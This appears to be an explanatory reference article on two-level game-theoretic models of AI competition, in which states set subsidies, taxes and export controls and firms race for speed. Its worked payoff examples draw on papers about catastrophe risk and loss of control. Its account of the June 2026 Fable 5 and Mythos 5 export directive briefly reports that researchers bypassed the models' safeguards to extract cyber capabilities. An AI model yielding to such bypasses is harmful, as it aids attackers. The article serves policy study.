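# Two-level models of AI rivalry: firms racing each other while states subsidize, regulate and restrict them

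## Background: the race between firms and the race between states

Companies that develop advanced AI compete for customers, investment and technical leadership, while their governments compete for income, security and influence. The two rivalries are linked because a government can change what its firms gain from moving fast by subsidizing them, taxing or rationing their computing power, setting safety rules, blocking exports and deciding which foreign products may enter its market. Economists can study both rivalries together with two-level models, in which states choose policies, and firms take those policies as given when choosing how to compete. The central question is how foreign firms and governments respond when one government changes its own firms' incentives.

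In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government, rather than their employers, to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

### The firms, the states and the chips

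*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own model families. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs keep most of theirs proprietary. In *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, a September Associated Press report, Chan and Castillo (2026) wrote that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were rapidly closing the American lead. Gul writes that much of the debate is now over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months.

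A firm's home state is the state whose law and industrial policy it is mainly subject to. A home state and its firms are separate players, not a single "China" or "America", because Chinese developers compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign companies, and American labs also compete with each other.

All of these firms depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI systems. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. Huawei leads China's effort to develop alternatives. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant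 controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese rivals, so these claims are advocacy as well as analysis. Meituan, a food-delivery company, provided some contrary evidence by training its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

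Governments want more from AI than profit. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, reports that more than a third of the world's nations have an AI strategy backed by funding or incentives. Their officials want the economic benefits and control over how their country designs, uses and governs the technology, and some think that national security requires them to hold other countries back. Most countries have not discriminated against foreign firms, and those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI.

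Governments use different instruments. The United States funds research and limits China's access to chips, capital and personal data. China has used subsidies, state-backed venture funds and forced technology transfer since it published a national AI plan in 2017, and it restricts the flow of data across its borders. The European Union invests public money and sets rules that foreign companies must follow to sell in its large market. Washington has also tried persuasion. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.

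Some of these policies enrich one country by making another poorer. The economist Joan Robinson described such measures in the 1930s, when governments manipulated currencies and tariffs to protect jobs at home, and economists still call them beggar-thy-neighbour policies. Aaronson suggests that one might describe American restrictions on China's AI industry that way. Whether the label fits depends partly on how much weight one gives the security reasons for the restrictions.

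### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Take two cafés on the same street, each of which can open at six or at eight in the morning. The two owners are the players. A player's payoff is whatever that player is trying to get, which here is the day's profit in dollars:

| One café's profit | Rival opens at eight | Rival opens at six |
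|---|---|---|
| Opens at eight | 100 | 60 |
| Opens at six | 120 | 80 |

Opening early costs extra wages, but it wins commuters from a café that is still shut. An owner earns 20 dollars more by opening at six, whatever the rival does. Both therefore open at six and earn 80 dollars each, although both would earn 100 if they opened at eight. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

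The equilibrium here is a prisoner's dilemma because it leaves every player worse off than mutual restraint would. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to both labs and countries: everyone may be safer if they all slow down together, but any that slows down alone risks losing.

Now suppose delivery vans at dawn wake the people who live above the cafés. The owners leave this lost sleep out of their decision because it costs them nothing. A harm that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality.

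The town council could respond with a fee for opening before eight. This creates a game in stages, in which the council sets the fee and the owners then choose their hours. To find the right fee, the council has to work backward, predicting what the owners would do at each possible fee before picking one. At 15 dollars, an owner still makes 5 dollars more by opening early than by waiting until eight, so the vans still come at dawn and the fee only raises money for the council. At 25 dollars, both owners wait until eight. The street is quiet, nobody pays the fee, and each café earns 100 dollars instead of 80. Two-level models of AI rivalry are solved backward in the same way, from the firms' choices to the governments' policies.

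### Safety, speed and the harm that falls on others

The safety-performance tradeoff is the degree to which making a system more capable makes a given level of safety harder to reach. To build a stronger model without increasing the risk, a lab needs little extra testing and research if the tradeoff is mild, but much more if it is steep.

A lab also has limited compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. More compute for one use leaves less for the others.

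*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simple race game to model how safety slows a company down. In each round, a company picks either a safe move, which costs money and takes it 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize. The race is expected to last nine rounds, in which a company that always plays safe covers 9 steps and one that never does covers 13.5. Each unsafe move also raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. Only that company bears the risk, so it has a reason to weigh it properly.

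Real AI companies have weaker reasons to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many possible harms fall on third parties, and that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bankruptcy law weakens the incentive further, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the effect of a race for market dominance to the distortions from insolvency risk, and argues for compulsory insurance so that insurers would enforce a minimum level of care.

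The catastrophe externality is the part of the expected harm from a firm's or state's speed that falls on others, so its size depends on who is deciding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faster schedule adds 100 units of expected harm, of which 1 falls on the firm's owners, 30 on other people in its home state and 69 on foreigners. The firm counts only the harm to its owners, so its externality is 99 units. A government that cares about all its citizens and nobody else counts 31 units, which leaves an externality of 69. That government would want the firm to go slower than the firm would choose, but still faster than would be best for the world as a whole.

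Gan calculates how this affects the speed of three labs in one country, with no foreign rival and no government acting as a player. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. When the labs race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one limit for all three to maximize their joint value, the same period takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

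The externality and the race for the prize together produce that gap. If the prize no longer depends on speed but each lab still counts only a third of the harm, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 percent. If the labs still race for the prize but count all of the hazard from their own research, it falls to 33 percent. Each problem makes the other worse, because a lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, and the prize makes the gain large.

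These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The common rule cuts that share to 0.06 percent, which is close to a ban, and development still finishes only because the labs' stock of compute doubles every six months. Even this rule protects only the value of the labs, and including harm to everyone else in the calculation would justify still more caution.

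Papers disagree about whether a larger catastrophe makes racing less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it may not. If disaster would hit every player equally, the loss appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so its size does not deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a different answer for two firms that can change their speed at any moment. In their model, danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are possible, and when the danger is high, only restraint is. The firms care only about their own lost profits, so the result does not depend on altruism.

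A player's selfish reason to hold back seems to depend on whether doing so makes that player safer. A firm that expects the same disaster either way has no such reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm benefits from pausing because the pause gives safety time to catch up. A trailing firm gets no such benefit, so in their pacing equilibrium it keeps racing until it draws level. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a government that believes its firms are behind would see little safety benefit in slowing them.

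### What rivals do when one side slows

Opening early is worth 20 dollars to each café whatever the other does, so neither owner needs to watch the other. In a rivalry, though, each player's best choice usually depends on what the other does. Actions are strategic complements when one player doing more gives the other a stronger reason to do more. If one petrol station cuts its price, for example, the station across the road has a stronger reason to cut too. Actions are strategic substitutes when one player doing more gives the other less reason to do so. If one flatmate cleans the kitchen every day, the other has less reason to clean it. If speed in AI development is a strategic complement, then when one lab slows down, its rivals will slow somewhat too. If it is a substitute, they will speed up and undo part of the benefit.

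Theory alone does not settle whether one lab's restraint leads its rivals to slow down or speed up. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab will be worth even if it loses. One lab's restraint improves the odds of all its rivals. If the prize is large, a rival with better odds has noticeably more to lose in a catastrophe, so it slows down. If the prize is small, the main effect is to make the race closer, so extra speed helps the rival more and it speeds up. When one of three equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than three times a losing lab's value, and speed up if it is less. With four labs the threshold is eight times, and with two the rival always slows. These results are about firms, with government policy held fixed.

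Now suppose one café is just across the town line, where the 25-dollar fee does not apply. The café inside the town now opens at eight and earns 60 dollars. The one outside still opens at six, and its profit rises from 80 to 120 dollars. The town gets a little more quiet, but much of what it gives up is business that its own café loses to the neighboring town. American labs and officials raise the same objection to slowing down alone. Axios reports that they fear it would cede the frontier to China.

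But the neighboring town also has a council. It might copy the fee if its own residents are losing sleep, do nothing and enjoy the extra business, or pay its café to open at five.

AI companies are already trying to influence that second reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He says some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support, so even the part of the plan that concerns only firms depends on their home states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for the United States to seek coordination on safety with China while keeping its export controls in place, and welcomes the White House's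 steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing. The United States would be asking the Chinese government to slow its firms, and the export controls would limit how fast those firms could go if it refused.

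## What makes a model two-level

In the first stage of a two-level model, each government chooses its policy without knowing the other's choice. In the second, the firms see both policies and decide how hard to compete. Working backward from the firms' decisions, as the town council did with its cafés, gives each government's payoff for every pair of policies. The solution is a Nash equilibrium between the governments, in which each takes into account how firms in both countries would react if it changed its policy.

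Unlike the council, which had to predict only its own cafés, a government in a two-level model also faces a rival government. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026), a trade model that is not about AI, has this full structure. Two governments subsidize firms that invest in cheaper production, and the firms then compete. When one government raises its subsidy, the other raises its own. The home government can also set a tax, and even with only two firms, no formula gives its best combination of tax and subsidy.

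### A contest with two firms and two governments

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Two states each have one firm. The firms compete for a prize worth 100, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Effort costs 1 per unit. Each government decides only whether to pay half of its firm's costs.

If a firm puts in x units of effort and its rival puts in r, one more unit raises the firm's expected prize by 100r/(x + r)². The firm keeps adding effort until that gain falls to what it pays per unit. Without subsidies, both firms stop at 25 units, for a total of 50. If only the home government subsidizes, its firm goes up to 44.4 units and the foreign firm cuts back to 22.2. Total effort is then 66.7, and the home firm has a two-in-three chance of winning. If both governments subsidize, each firm puts in 50 units. Total effort is then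 100, and each firm's chance of winning is again one half.

A state's payoff is its chance of winning times the value it puts on winning, minus its firm's effort at the true cost of 1 per unit. The subsidy itself drops out, because the firm receives what the taxpayers pay. Suppose each state values winning at 200, twice as much as its firm does, because it expects security and tax revenue on top of the firm's profit. Each cell gives the home state's payoff first:

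| Winning is worth 200 | Foreign state: no subsidy | Foreign state: subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Home state: no subsidy | 75, 75 | 44.4, 88.9 |
| Home state: subsidy | 88.9, 44.4 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better with a subsidy whatever the other does, but when both subsidize, each ends up with 50 instead of 75. If only the home state subsidizes, it gains 13.9. Of this, 8.6 comes from its own firm trying harder, which the state wants because the firm ignores half of what winning is worth to the country. The other 5.3 comes from the foreign firm reducing its effort, which a government would miss if it assumed that foreign effort would stay at 25. When both states subsidize, neither has better odds than it had without subsidies, each country puts in 25 more units of effort, and each firm's expected profit is still 25.

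The result changes if the state values winning at 100, as its firm does:

| Winning is worth 100 | Foreign state: no subsidy | Foreign state: subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Home state: no subsidy | 25, 25 | 11.1, 22.2 |
| Home state: subsidy | 22.2, 11.1 | 0, 0 |

Now a lone subsidy lowers the home state's payoff from 25 to 22.2, because the home firm was already putting in the right amount of effort for its country and the subsidy pushes it past that. The foreign firm responds by cutting its effort, which recovers some of the loss. If foreign effort stayed at 25, the payoff would be only 19.6. Since a state that subsidizes still loses overall, neither does.

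Finally, go back to a value of 200 and add a risk of disaster. Each unit of effort, by either firm, costs each state 0.2 in expected harm:

| Winning is worth 200, with disaster risk | Foreign state: no subsidy | Foreign state: subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Home state: no subsidy | 65, 65 | 31.1, 75.6 |
| Home state: subsidy | 75.6, 31.1 | 30, 30 |

A state that subsidizes alone gains 13.9 before counting the harm, and its subsidy adds 16.7 units of effort and so 3.3 of harm. A state that answers a foreign subsidy with its own gains only 5.6 before counting the harm, and it adds 33.3 units of effort and so 6.7 of harm. The second state therefore does better not to subsidize. The game has two stable outcomes, each with exactly one state subsidizing, and each government wants to commit first so that the other won't subsidize. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers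 head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

In all three tables, a government gains less from a subsidy when the rival government already subsidizes. In the trade model of *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, one government's subsidy makes the other want a larger one. In both models, governments move first and firms second, so whether subsidies escalate depends on how the firms compete, not on the order of moves.

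### Models with firms but no rival governments

Most economic models of the AI race have only firms as players. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and no governments, and Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard has three labs and no governments. Other models include policy but take it as given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) does this with compute prices, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does it with mergers and limits on resources. Such models can show how firms would respond to cheaper chips or a merger, but not whether a government would choose that policy or how a foreign government would respond to it.

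Some models include a government, but only one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) compares policies for a market in which one company provides AI and others build products on it. Policies that strengthen competition over quality reliably help consumers but cut the profits of the companies building the products. Compute subsidies can help everyone in the chain, but only under certain conditions. A policymaker with no foreign rival can choose between these policies by their effects on this market alone, but if there were a rival, a subsidy might also provoke a foreign subsidy or make a foreign firm scale back, either of which would change its value.

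A model's welfare results also depend on whether it deducts the cost of subsidies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) measures a government subsidy's effect on welfare by adding profits and consumers' gains without deducting the cost of the subsidy. In the contest with a value of 100, this method would show a country that subsidizes alone raising its payoff from 25 to 44.4, but its payoff falls to 22.2 once the subsidy is deducted.

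### Putnam's two-level game

Political scientists use a similar name for something else. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, starts with the Bonn summit of 1978, where governments agreed to policies they would not have adopted on their own. The deal depended both on pressure from abroad and on people in each country who already wanted the policy their government was promising.

In Putnam's account, a national leader negotiates with foreign leaders and with domestic groups at the same time. An agreement survives only if the domestic groups ratify it, either in a formal vote or by going along with it. A country's win-set is the set of agreements these groups would accept, and two countries can settle only on an agreement in both win-sets. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic opposition prevented ratification.

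In Putnam's two-level game, domestic groups accept or reject a bargain between governments. The firms in a two-level model of AI rivalry instead take policy as given and choose their effort, and the governments need not be negotiating at all. Both ideas apply when states consider a treaty. In the first payoff table, an agreement to end both subsidies would raise each state's payoff from 50 to 75. Putnam would ask whether anyone at home could stop it. The firms would have no reason to try, since they expect a profit of 25 either way. But a firm would fight its government's decision to end its subsidy alone, because the firm's profit would fall from 25 to 11.1.

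### Models that treat each country as one player

Models of rivalry between states usually leave out firms. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge rises randomly over time through three levels. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1 that the paper calls enmity.

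Stafford and colleagues find that making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In a race with a leader, a laggard and enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and the states deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that cut the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 would raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Larger improvements reduce the danger.

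They also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. If it caught up, it could have the same chance of winning with less risk. When enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits and the uneven race is safer. These results describe the best case because they are based on the equilibrium with the least risk wherever there are several.

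In this model, states learn at a fixed speed and effort costs nothing. A subsidy works by changing effort, so it would have no effect here. Stafford and colleagues suggest adding effort in future work.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, models two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country's main decision is whether to keep a baseline pace or accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country at baseline beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

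Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. When c is 10, two countries at baseline get 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 50. When c is 20, accelerating alone would bring only 56, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, at 40 each, because a country that stayed at baseline while its rival accelerated would get 24. The countries then need to trust each other enough to pick the better outcome.

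The contest with disaster risk produced a game of Chicken. That cannot happen in Abraham and colleagues' model, because the full harm occurs as soon as one country accelerates. The second country adds no danger, so it has no safety reason to hold back. They list this assumption among the model's limitations. If a lone accelerator caused 10 units of harm and two caused 30, the second country would get a payoff of 34 by staying at baseline and 30 by accelerating, and the game would become Chicken. Whether a government should expect its rival to match its speed or give way therefore depends partly on how much danger the second country adds.

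In a second version, the countries choose a pace that lasts until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. This makes restraint easier if AGI is far off and a steady pace brings higher returns until then. With the numbers above, a cost of 10 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, restraint is stable if a country earns at least 0.7 more per round from joint restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more per round.

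*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system if it wins, which would harm both states. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to win. A state will pause if its rival pauses once the harm exceeds 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but it will pause while its rival races only once the harm exceeds about 8.9 times that value.

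Both states race when the cost of losing control is below the lower threshold, and both pause when it is above the higher one. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Unequal states can also choose differently. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time at equal safety, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues argue that pauses are becoming more plausible because experts and the public worry more about losing control. That worry is evidence of how people perceive the risk, but it does not show that governments already put the cost above either threshold.

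In Root's (2026) model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China can sabotage each other. In equilibrium they do, although both would grow most if they cooperated. The prospect of decisive weapons or preemptive strikes worsens the outcome. Adding the shared risks of AGI to the model could make cooperation possible.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closer to joining the levels by adding a foreign rival to a model of domestic AI development, but does not solve for the choices of labs and governments together. None of the models in this table has rival governments setting policies to which competing firms then respond:

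| Model | Who chooses | Policies in the model | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Firms choose safety and performance | Compute prices and subsidies, from outside | What governments do |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources between speed and safety | Mergers, resource limits and public entry, from outside | The industry's total resources |
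| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms choose their speed | None | How fast safety improves |
| Gan, on labs | Labs choose how much compute goes to research | A common rule, as a benchmark | Safety effort and compute growth |
| *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* | An AI provider and the firms that use it | One policymaker's subsidies and competition policy | No foreign government |
| *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* | AI developers and a company that deploys their models | One government's subsidy | No foreign government |
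| Stafford and colleagues | Two states choose when and what to deploy | None | Speed of learning |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two states choose a pace | The pace itself | Prizes, and the chance of AGI in each round |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states race or pause | A moratorium | The capability gap and the cost of losing control |
| Root | The United States and China | Cooperation or sabotage | No separate firms |
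| Gan, on countries | Two governments pause or advance | A monitored pause | National payoffs and the follower's research path |

### Whether one player can stand in for a country

Abraham and colleagues justify leaving firms out by assuming that countries guide firms' choices. Roussel and colleagues treat the same simplification as a limitation, noting the "countless nested games among the actors within the nations". They give the example of American elections, which may favor short-term policies over the country's long-term interest. Games among firms are another example.

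Merging each government with its firm into one player that chooses effort directly tests how much the simplification matters in the contest. If each merged player values winning at 200, each puts in 50 units and gets 50, as when both governments subsidized. If each values winning at 100, each puts in 25 and gets 25, which also matches the two-level result. Leaving the firms out doesn't change the results in these cases, but the match at 200 depends on the size of the subsidy. This subsidy halves the cost of effort, which makes a firm with a prize of 100 behave like one with a prize of 200.

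With disaster risk, the two-level game and the game with merged players give different results. The merged players each put in 41.7 units and get 41.7, while in the two-level game one state subsidizes and the other gives way. More flexible subsidies would only partly close the gap. If governments could pay any share of their firms' costs, one equilibrium would match the merged players' result, with each government paying 40 percent. In another, one government would pay 89 percent and the other nothing. The merged players have no lopsided equilibrium like this, because neither can commit to a policy before the effort begins.

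The difference is larger when each country has two firms. Suppose a state values winning at 100, whichever of its firms wins, and leave out subsidies and disaster risk. The four firms put in 75 units of effort in total, compared with 50 from two merged players, because firms now also compete with others from their own country. Each state's payoff falls from 25 to 12.5. A government would gain nothing by taxing effort alone, because foreign firms would win more often and cancel the savings. If both governments charged 0.5 per unit, total effort would fall to 50 and each state would get 25 again. This problem would not appear in a model with one player per country.

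The United States and China each have several frontier developers, so the case with two firms per country is closer to the real race than the case with one. A model can also go wrong by including several domestic firms but no foreign rival. Gan finds that adding a foreign rival can reverse the ranking of domestic safety rules.

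## Where the interests of AI firms and their home states diverge

In the contest example, a state and its firm disagreed only about how much winning was worth and how bad a disaster would be. Real governments and AI companies have more to disagree about. Some of these differences make a government want its firms to go faster than they would choose to, and others make it want them to go slower.

### One decision, two sets of accounts

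Suppose an AI company can release a model three months early by spending an extra $50 million. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what the company and its home state would each gain or lose. In this example, the state gives equal weight to all its citizens, who include all the company's owners.

| Effect of releasing early | Company | Home state | Compared with the company, this makes the state want |
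|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | −50 | −50 | The same speed |
| Profit from new customers at home | +20 | +20 | The same speed |
| Profit taken from another domestic firm | +40 | 0 | Less speed |
| Profit from foreign sales | +30 | +30 | The same speed |
| Tax at 20 percent of profit | −8 | 0 | More speed |
| Benefit to customers at home beyond what they pay | 0 | +25 | More speed |
| Expected harm to people at home | −1 | −31 | Less speed |
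| National security | 0 | +15 or −15 | More speed or less |
| Total | +31 | +9 or −21 | |

The company gains 31 by releasing the model early, so it does. The state also prefers an early release if the model would strengthen national security, for example by helping to defend hospitals and power grids against hackers. If the model would help hackers more than defenders, the state loses 21 from an early release and would rather wait.

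Rivalry between domestic firms causes the largest gap between a firm's interests and its home state's. A customer who switches from one American lab to another brings money to the second lab, but the United States as a whole gains no profit. Harm to citizens who don't own the company causes the next largest gap. Consumer benefit makes a sale worth more to the state than to the company, because a company can rarely charge people the full value of what they get. A tax on profit has a weaker effect, because it shrinks the company's gain without turning it into a loss. A charge on revenue, like the US government's share of Nvidia's sales to China, can discourage a sale altogether.

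Foreign sales are worth the same to a firm and its home state only under the example's assumptions. If some of the owners lived abroad, part of the profit would leave the country and the state would care less about earning it. A government may also see a sale as a source of influence or a danger. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, defended chip sales to China by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Security officials wanted to stop the same sales because the chips could strengthen China's military.

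The table also leaves out time. Suppose buying foreign chips brings a company 10 today but costs it 20 in ten years, when a foreign government cuts off the supply. A company that discounts the future at 15 percent a year counts that loss as 4.9 and buys the chips. A government that discounts at 3 percent counts it as 14.9 and would prefer that the company not buy them. A patient state therefore wants its firms to move more slowly now if the costs come later, though a government facing an election may be less patient than its firms.

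### What a state can see and what it can threaten

A government's relationship with an AI company resembles what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on an agent who knows more and has different interests. A homeowner, for example, can't see whether a builder's wiring is sound. Similarly, a government can read what an AI company publishes, but it cannot easily see how carefully the company tests its models, what the models can do without their safeguards, or how much research the company gives up for safety.

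The less likely a government is to detect a violation, the larger the penalty it needs to deter one. Suppose a company would save 10 by skipping a safety test, and would lose 40 if the government found out and restricted its business. The company runs the test only if the chance of being caught is at least 25 percent. If it could escape the restriction by moving the work abroad at a cost of 15, it would never lose more than 15, so the chance of being caught would have to be at least two-thirds. This option makes a multinational company harder to control, and raising the penalty above 15 would not deter it further.

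The government must also be willing to carry out its threat, but shutting down a leading lab would take useful products away from the country's citizens and might help foreign rivals. Labs can also try to change what the government wants, for instance through campaign spending.

### The June 2026 model license

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the government.

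The government responded on the evening of June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Giving any of them access now required an export license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Neither column of the table would include these users' losses, except where they reduced Anthropic's sales.

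Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken requests for a fix seriously enough. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

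The government has not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license. The department had often done this for chip exports, but never so broadly. Some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which is some evidence against that suspicion, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

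The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). If it failed to do so, the department could bring the restrictions back. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

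Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and compute for research. Most of this helps the government judge risks that it could not easily assess for itself in June. Under the settlement, a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also burdens customers by blocking more of their harmless coding requests.

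These events fit the principal-agent account well. A government that could not determine how dangerous a model was made a severe threat, then withdrew it in exchange for more information and a promise of cooperation. The events are weaker evidence that the government wanted to move more slowly than the company for safety reasons, because a loss of trust or an older quarrel could also explain the order. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a law with a transparent and fair process for doing so. It also had few outside options. Foreign offices would not have helped, because the directive covered foreign users and employees wherever they were.

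### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

The Chinese government has kept its companies from buying chips that they want and the United States is willing to sell. The first reported step came in August 2025, when Beijing discouraged the use of certain foreign AI chips (Global Trade Alert, 2025). The next month, China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In November 2025 Beijing reportedly banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers.

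The dispute grew when Washington allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about 27,000 dollars each, for a total of roughly 54 billion dollars. In the week that the United States formally approved the exports, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that officials gave no reasons. Beijing might have wanted to protect domestic chipmakers or to gain leverage in talks with Washington. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) later reported that Chinese concerns about the domestic chip industry contributed to the delay, and that Beijing cited a cybersecurity risk.

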